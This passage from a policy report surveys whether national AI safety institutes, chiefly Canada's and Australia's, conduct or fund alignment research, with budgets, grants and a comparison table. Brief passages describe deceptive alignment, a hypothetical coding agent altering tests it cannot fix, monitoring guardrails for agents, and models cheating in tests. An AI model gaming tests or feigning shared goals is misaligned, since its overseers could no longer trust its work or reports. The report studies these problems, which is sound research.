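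The center's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days. The next director resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then. Lutnick had meanwhile invited two White House officials to help manage the center: the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

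Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that displease the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Either way, working more closely with officials who have urgent questions makes long-term research less likely.

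The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking why in August. The halt was not total, since NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August, and two documents that must be later than the September order because they use the term "super intelligence". One sets out practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. The other, draft SP 2400-801, covers how to measure "uplift", or how much AI improves what people can do, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The center can evidently still produce guidance without a permanent director, but the new draft is again about how to test.

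## Canada and the other members of the Network

The Canadian institute mostly pays other people to do its research. The government launched it in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years and placed it in the industry ministry, where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and works with foreign partners. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the research has two streams. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's research organisation, carries out projects on official priorities such as cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds academics, pays for projects that researchers propose themselves. Davidson's *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (2026) puts CIFAR's share at C$27 million, more than half of the total.

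An academic can win money for alignment theory under this arrangement even if no official needs the answer. In 2026 the Government of Canada also promised C$50 million to expand the institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) lists three uses for the money: tracking emerging risks, technical research and model evaluations.

### Canada's government-directed projects

By late 2025 the institute had started 13 projects with the NRC, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister responsible for AI. Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous agents, and benchmarks for AI models. None of the subjects in the briefing is clearly alignment research, though the institute's priorities for that year included new techniques for making AI systems safer,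 which could cover alignment methods.

In 2026 the NRC advertised a job, paying C$119,688 to C$168,192, to set up an AI Safety Lab with money from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The lab's staff will test advanced models, write repeatable protocols and create benchmarks. Applicants needed experience of evaluating models or attacking them to find weaknesses, and the NRC's *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)* does not mention alignment. The institute mentions "in-house expertise" on its website, but its first blog post, from July 2026, is about what evaluators should report. None of these documents identifies an alignment researcher at the institute or the NRC.

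Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. They plan to share information on risks, work on common standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the collaboration as combining Canadian strength in research with British expertise in testing. It does not mention alignment, though the two institutes had pooled money for work on it a year earlier.

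### CIFAR's grants

CIFAR has announced four sets of awards:

| Date | Type of award | Projects | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 each |
| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 each |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project grants | 4 | C$165,000 each for the first year |
| March 2026 | Catalyst Projects | 8 | More than C$1 million in total |

Together these total 24 projects and just over C$4 million, about 15% of CIFAR's C$27 million. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), an entry in a list of funding competitions, describes a call for up to three more Solution Networks, with a deadline in April 2026.

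Most of the 24 projects are not alignment research. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* reports the funding of the two Solution Networks, which deal with synthetic evidence in court and AI systems' bias against dialects. Other grant holders work on foreign disinformation, self-driving chemistry laboratories and Indigenous control of data.

A few of the Catalyst awards do fit the definition. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) describes a project by Gillian Hadfield, who studies how institutions settle conflicts between people's values and is using debate to assess and improve how AI agents reason about norms. At UK AISI, debate was meant to help a judge reach the correct answer, whereas Hadfield's agents face questions on which people legitimately disagree, so they need to learn how a society reconciles competing preferences.

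Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist in Toronto, is working on specifications of desired behaviour. One possible tool would extract formal rules from a training manual. People could inspect these rules, and developers could use them to assess or train an agent. Yoshua Bengio's project is closer to control research. He is training a model to infer the hidden reasons behind a statement, in order to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

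The second group of Catalyst awards went to projects based in the social sciences and humanities. In one of them, Clemens Possnig, Elliot Creager and Rohit Lamba are using economic theory to study whose preferences a language model should follow. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, which reveals the order of their preferences but not how strongly they hold them. Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, mentions quadratic voting as one of the team's techniques. Casting *n* votes on an issue uses *n*² credits, so someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on a single issue or five votes on each of four. People can therefore put more weight on what matters most to them, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last, so dominating any one decision takes many credits. This is theoretical work on alignment,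 though it concerns what a model should aim for and leaves open how to ensure that the model pursues it.

Some projects with "alignment" in their titles are not alignment research. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht received a grant for work on "deceptive alignment", which is alignment researchers' term for a model only pretending to share its trainers' goals. But he is studying whether patients trust a medical chatbot too much because it seems to care about them.

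Some results are now appearing. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026), a November paper on checking agents against written rules while they run, acknowledges a Catalyst Grant. It also acknowledges several other funders, including Canada's signals intelligence agency, so the work is only partly attributable to the institute.

### Canada's share of the Alignment Project

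Canada's clearest commitment to alignment research is the C$1 million that its institute pledged to UK AISI's fund through CIFAR. The Government of Canada (2025) announced the pledge in July 2025, when it made up about 3.4% of the coalition's C$29 million. Davidson (2025) explained in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* that the money was specifically for Canadian research. Canada could therefore spend its contribution at home and still gain access to the British team's selection process and technical support.

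*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four researchers received grants. Each gets C$165,000 for one year and may get a second year of funding. The first year costs C$660,000 in total, so the original pledge would not cover a full second year for all four.

Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable guarantees about groups of AI agents that work together. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, is generating training data from simulated high-energy physics. Researchers know the quantities that produced the data, so they can check whether a model has learned them, which is impossible with text from the internet.

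Linglong Kong, a statistician at the University of Alberta and a fellow at the Alberta research institute Amii, is studying whether developers can effectively correct a model that starts misbehaving after release (Amii, 2026). Suppose a coding agent learns to alter the tests on its software when it cannot fix the software. Its developers could collect examples and train it further while it is in use, which is called online fine-tuning. Kong wants a statistical theory of how well this works with few examples, especially when the behaviour resists correction. If such corrections prove ineffective, developers would know that they need more fundamental safeguards.

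Bei Jiang, a colleague of Kong's at Alberta, is working on failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model passes all *n* independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Ten thousand tests without a failure rule out a rate above about 3 in 10,000, but at that rate, a model handling tens of millions of conversations a day would still fail thousands of times. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

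Jiang plans to use statistical tools for rare events, which engineers and others already apply to unlikely disasters. One common tool divides the route to a failure into stages. Suppose a model begins to go along with a dangerous request in 1 of 100 conversations, gives some harmful detail in 1 of 100 of those, and gives complete instructions in 1 of 100 of those. The overall rate is one in a million, but an evaluator can restart the model many times from each stage and estimate the three probabilities separately. With 3,000 runs per stage, or 9,000 in total, about 30 runs from each stage would reach the next, which is enough for a rough estimate. A poor choice of stages can make the result unreliable.

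Jiang's project is a measurement method, so on a strict reading it counts as evaluation, even though an alignment fund pays for it. Jin's and Kong's projects are theoretical alignment research. The Canadian institute funds such research on a scale that would support a few small academic groups, but it has no known theorists of its own.

### Australia

Australia's new institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It has A$29.4 million for four years (Weatherall, 2026, *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*). That is about A$7 million a year, compared with A$11 million a year for Singapore's institute. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, described the Australian institute as "a national testing capability".

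Australia's institute had joined the Alignment Project by February 2026. The size of its contribution is not public, as AISI announced £12 million in additional funding without giving a figure for Australia. Excluding OpenAI's contribution, at most £6.4 million of this came from Australia, Microsoft and the other three new partners combined. The Canadian and Australian institutes are the only national institutes besides the UK's that the Alignment Project lists among its backers.

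Australia may also be doing alignment research through another public body. Weatherall writes that the institute is working on alignment with CSIRO, the national science agency, and on the risks of interacting agents with the Gradient Institute, a research non-profit. CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026) mainly argues that alignment cannot depend on any one AI becoming perfectly trustworthy. The piece suggests an interest in safeguards around models as well as in how to train them, but it does not describe the joint work or how much of it the institute's own staff do.

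Australia's AI Safety Institute has in-house technical specialists and says it conducts research as well as supporting it. Its three named subjects all involve understanding or measuring AI systems. They are how advanced systems behave in complex settings, how risks change as AI systems interact with people and each other, and how to detect emerging risks. The institute has also advertised for a head of research and testing. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Head of AI Safety Research and Testing* lists duties that centre on assessing frontier models, though applicants could offer experience of "safety tuning" (training a model to behave more safely) as a qualification. The new head could steer the institute towards alignment, as Irving did in London, but would have a much smaller budget.

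### Singapore and South Korea

The institutes of Singapore and South Korea are the most likely exceptions to the general pattern, because both are part of research organisations. Singapore's belongs to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already employs computer scientists and can pay them to work on questions with no immediate use in policy. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations listed the design of safe models among the Singapore institute's activities, and this work could well include training methods.

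The institute's work with other governments has been on testing. The Singapore Consensus gives alignment a prominent place but did not fund projects. There is no clear evidence that the institute has a theoretical or experimental alignment programme, but its role in safe model design is too vague to rule one out.

Because the institute is part of a university, it is also hard to say what counts as its work. A professor at Nanyang might publish a paper on training honest models without any money or direction from the institute. A fair comparison with UK AISI would include only papers written by the institute's staff or funded by its grants.

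South Korea's institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory with a long history of applied engineering. It took part in the Network's language tests. The money South Korea promised at the Network's launch is for research on synthetic content, not alignment. The laboratory could house an alignment team more easily than a ministry could, but there is no public sign that it has one.

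### Japan, the EU, France and Kenya

Japan's institute is the clearest example of a member with no known alignment research, since it announced in 2024 that it would do no research and development of its own. It has no published record of awarding grants for alignment research either. The institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency and led the Network's 2025 language exercise with Singapore and the UK, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

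The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, mainly applies the EU's AI Act. Under the act, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Companies may need better methods to comply, so the office can influence alignment research without doing any. The published record contains no alignment research by the office's staff. The EU also funds science through other programmes, so a lack of grants from the office would be weak evidence of low European support for the field.

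France's institute, INESIA, is a partnership of existing public bodies under the general secretariat that coordinates defence and security for the prime minister. The partners include the national cybersecurity agency, a measurement and testing laboratory, and Inria, the national computer science research institute. INESIA's name refers to evaluation and security, and its 2026 advice to the Network was about testing. Inria's researchers could study alignment, as those at Nanyang could, but there is no published record of such a project under INESIA.

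Kenya's only known contributions to the Network are to joint testing. The Australian department's account of the language tests lists Kenya among the "AI Safety Institutes and government mandated offices" that took part, but doesn't name the Kenyan body. The published record doesn't show that body doing or funding any alignment research.

The table covers the institutes' own work and the grants they fund, but not other government programmes. "None documented" means that no such work appears in the published record, not that the institute has said it does none.

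| Member | Alignment research in-house? | Funds alignment research? | Is any of it theoretical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes: a theory team from 2024 to mid-2026, and some experiments | Yes, through the Alignment Project | Yes, in-house until the departures and still through grants |
| US | None documented; the closest work is on models that cheat in tests | None documented | None documented |
| Canada | None documented | Yes, through CIFAR and the Alignment Project | Yes, through grants |
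| Australia | Unclear: joint work with CSIRO | Yes, through the Alignment Project; sum not public | Yes, in the fund it supports |
| Singapore | Unclear: its work includes safe model design | None documented | None documented |
| South Korea | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Japan | No, by its own 2024 statement | None documented | None documented |
| EU | None documented | None documented | None documented |
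| France | None documented | None documented | None documented |
| Kenya | None documented | None documented | None documented |
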